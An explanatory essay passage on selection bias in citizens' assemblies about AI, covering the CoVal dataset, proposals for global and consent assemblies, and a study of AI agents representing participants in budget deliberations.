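In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how people wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each of 986 prompts. On average, about 17 people contributed to each prompt, so a few unusual participants could make a large difference. The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible ones.

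For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, and another wanted it to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked. The core version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

To test the criteria, participants ranked new answers. A little over 60% of the time, they preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria. This was true of both the 685 returning participants and the 297 new ones from 31 countries, so the criteria work about as well for new recruits as for the people who wrote them. This is useful evidence, but the new recruits had also agreed to take part in a study of AI, and roughly a third of the original participants did not come back.

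### Proposals for assemblies on AI

Several groups want to give lottery panels a larger role in AI. The most ambitious proposal is the global assembly that Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed in September 2026. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will go off alone to catch a hare if they expect the others to leave. Similarly, AI companies and governments might all prefer a slower pace, but each fears that its rivals will race ahead.

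Landemore and Tang's solution is assurance. Inspectors need to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides trust needs to confirm it. Inspectors hired by the companies can't fully reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang's independent assembly might be more credible, but that would depend heavily on how the organisers recruited its members.

There is no world register to draw names from, and many countries lack a complete register of their own. Organisers could instead pick random points on a map, with more populous places more likely to be picked, and send recruiters to homes near each point. This would settle whom to invite, but some people would still decline. If recruiters simply went next door each time, the assembly would fill up with no record of how many people had refused, so recruiters would need to log each refusal.

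People's reasons for refusing would also differ from place to place. Some would decline for lack of time, as in Belgium, while others might fear trouble with their government or distrust a foreign organisation. Quotas by country would hide these differences.

An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Four people can't reflect the range of American opinion, and the US government might not trust an assembly with so few Americans. Giving extra seats to the countries that lead in AI would help, but it would weaken the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

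Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and "global citizen deliberation" central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign wants community decisions about AI to be informed by everyone they affect. No panel with a 5% acceptance rate can meet that standard through its members alone. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, so it could still ask organisers to record how they invited people and how many declined. A local assembly might recruit through community groups instead of a lottery. This could reach people who ignore official letters, but it would give organisers even less idea of who was missing.

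In Britain, a University of Edinburgh report calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The university's announcement, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, describes such assemblies as chosen by "random sampling designed to reflect the demographic makeup of the wider population". It does not mention people refusing to take part. The report's recommendations came from a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, not from a lottery-selected panel.

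Britain has no population register, so organisers write to postal addresses. At the 1.7% acceptance rate of the 2021 assembly on British democracy, organisers who wanted ten volunteers for each seat in a 100-seat assembly would have to send about 59,000 letters. A permanent assembly would have an advantage over a single event because, if it replaced its members regularly, the organisers could test different letters and rates of pay each time and follow up a sample of those who declined.

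Other researchers would let panels make decisions instead of only giving advice. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would decide on behalf of everyone whether a company may use their data, for example to train generative AI. They argue that asking each person individually is often impossible and rarely produces informed consent. Self-selection would be a particular problem for these assemblies, because people who guard their privacy most closely may be reluctant to send a stranger a form listing their age, education and origin. The assembly might then consent to something those people would have refused.

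### Can AI agents speak for people who decline?

An AI agent might stand in for people who won't give up a weekend to serve on a panel. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

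The researchers recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant tried three methods of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, and later rated each method out of 10.

| Process | What the participant did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent spoke for them | 6.9 |
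| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the policy | 6.1 |

In the paper's headline result, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one questionnaire. Agents closed just over half the satisfaction gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings that people gave during the process. In direct discussion, participants talked to four AI agents, not to other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly.

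All 746 participants in this study had joined Prolific, accepted the study and completed it, and each agent relied on an interview with the person it represented. Someone who throws the invitation away gives no interview, so this kind of agent can't represent them. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should include people who don't use online survey platforms, and describe agents as an "amplifier" of human input, not a replacement for it.

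A developer could instead invent the missing people. In earlier experiments, the researchers had a language model write life stories for characters who matched the population on traits such as age, gender and occupation. They did not intend these characters as accurate forecasts of human behaviour, and the characters were too easily satisfied to serve as such. All 1,000 of their discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents ended at the first opportunity. To produce lasting disagreement, the researchers had to change the topic to dividing a budget.

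Better simulations would still need a source for the opinions they simulate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people accept an invitation, and 60% of them support a measure, compared with 40% of those who decline. Support among all 10,000 is then 41%. A developer who creates 9,500 simulated people from the answers of volunteers with the same age, sex and education could easily get 60% again, with a margin of error of about one point, which would make the biased result look far more precise. The simulation could correct the bias only if the developer knew how people who decline differ from similar people who accept, and anyone who knew that could correct the original result without a simulation.

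Agents also introduce biases. In 5,947 simulated discussions, a character had more influence on the final budget if its agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, so a person's political influence could depend on which company's model represented them. Designers could limit message length and vary the speaking order, but 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

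Agents may be more useful for reaching people who would talk briefly but not attend a panel. Many people who declined the Belgian panels still agreed to talk to Jacquet, so organisers could interview a random sample of decliners and have agents present the interviewees' views to the panel. Each person could check what the agent had written. This would add real opinions from people whom panels normally miss, especially those who are short of time or afraid of speaking in public.

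Interviews by an AI agent would help less with people who decline because they dislike AI. In the DeepMind study, people who had used AI more and felt more positive about it were more satisfied with all three processes. Someone who wants nothing to do with AI may be no more willing to talk to an agent than to join an assembly, so organisers would probably need a human interviewer to find out what that person thinks.
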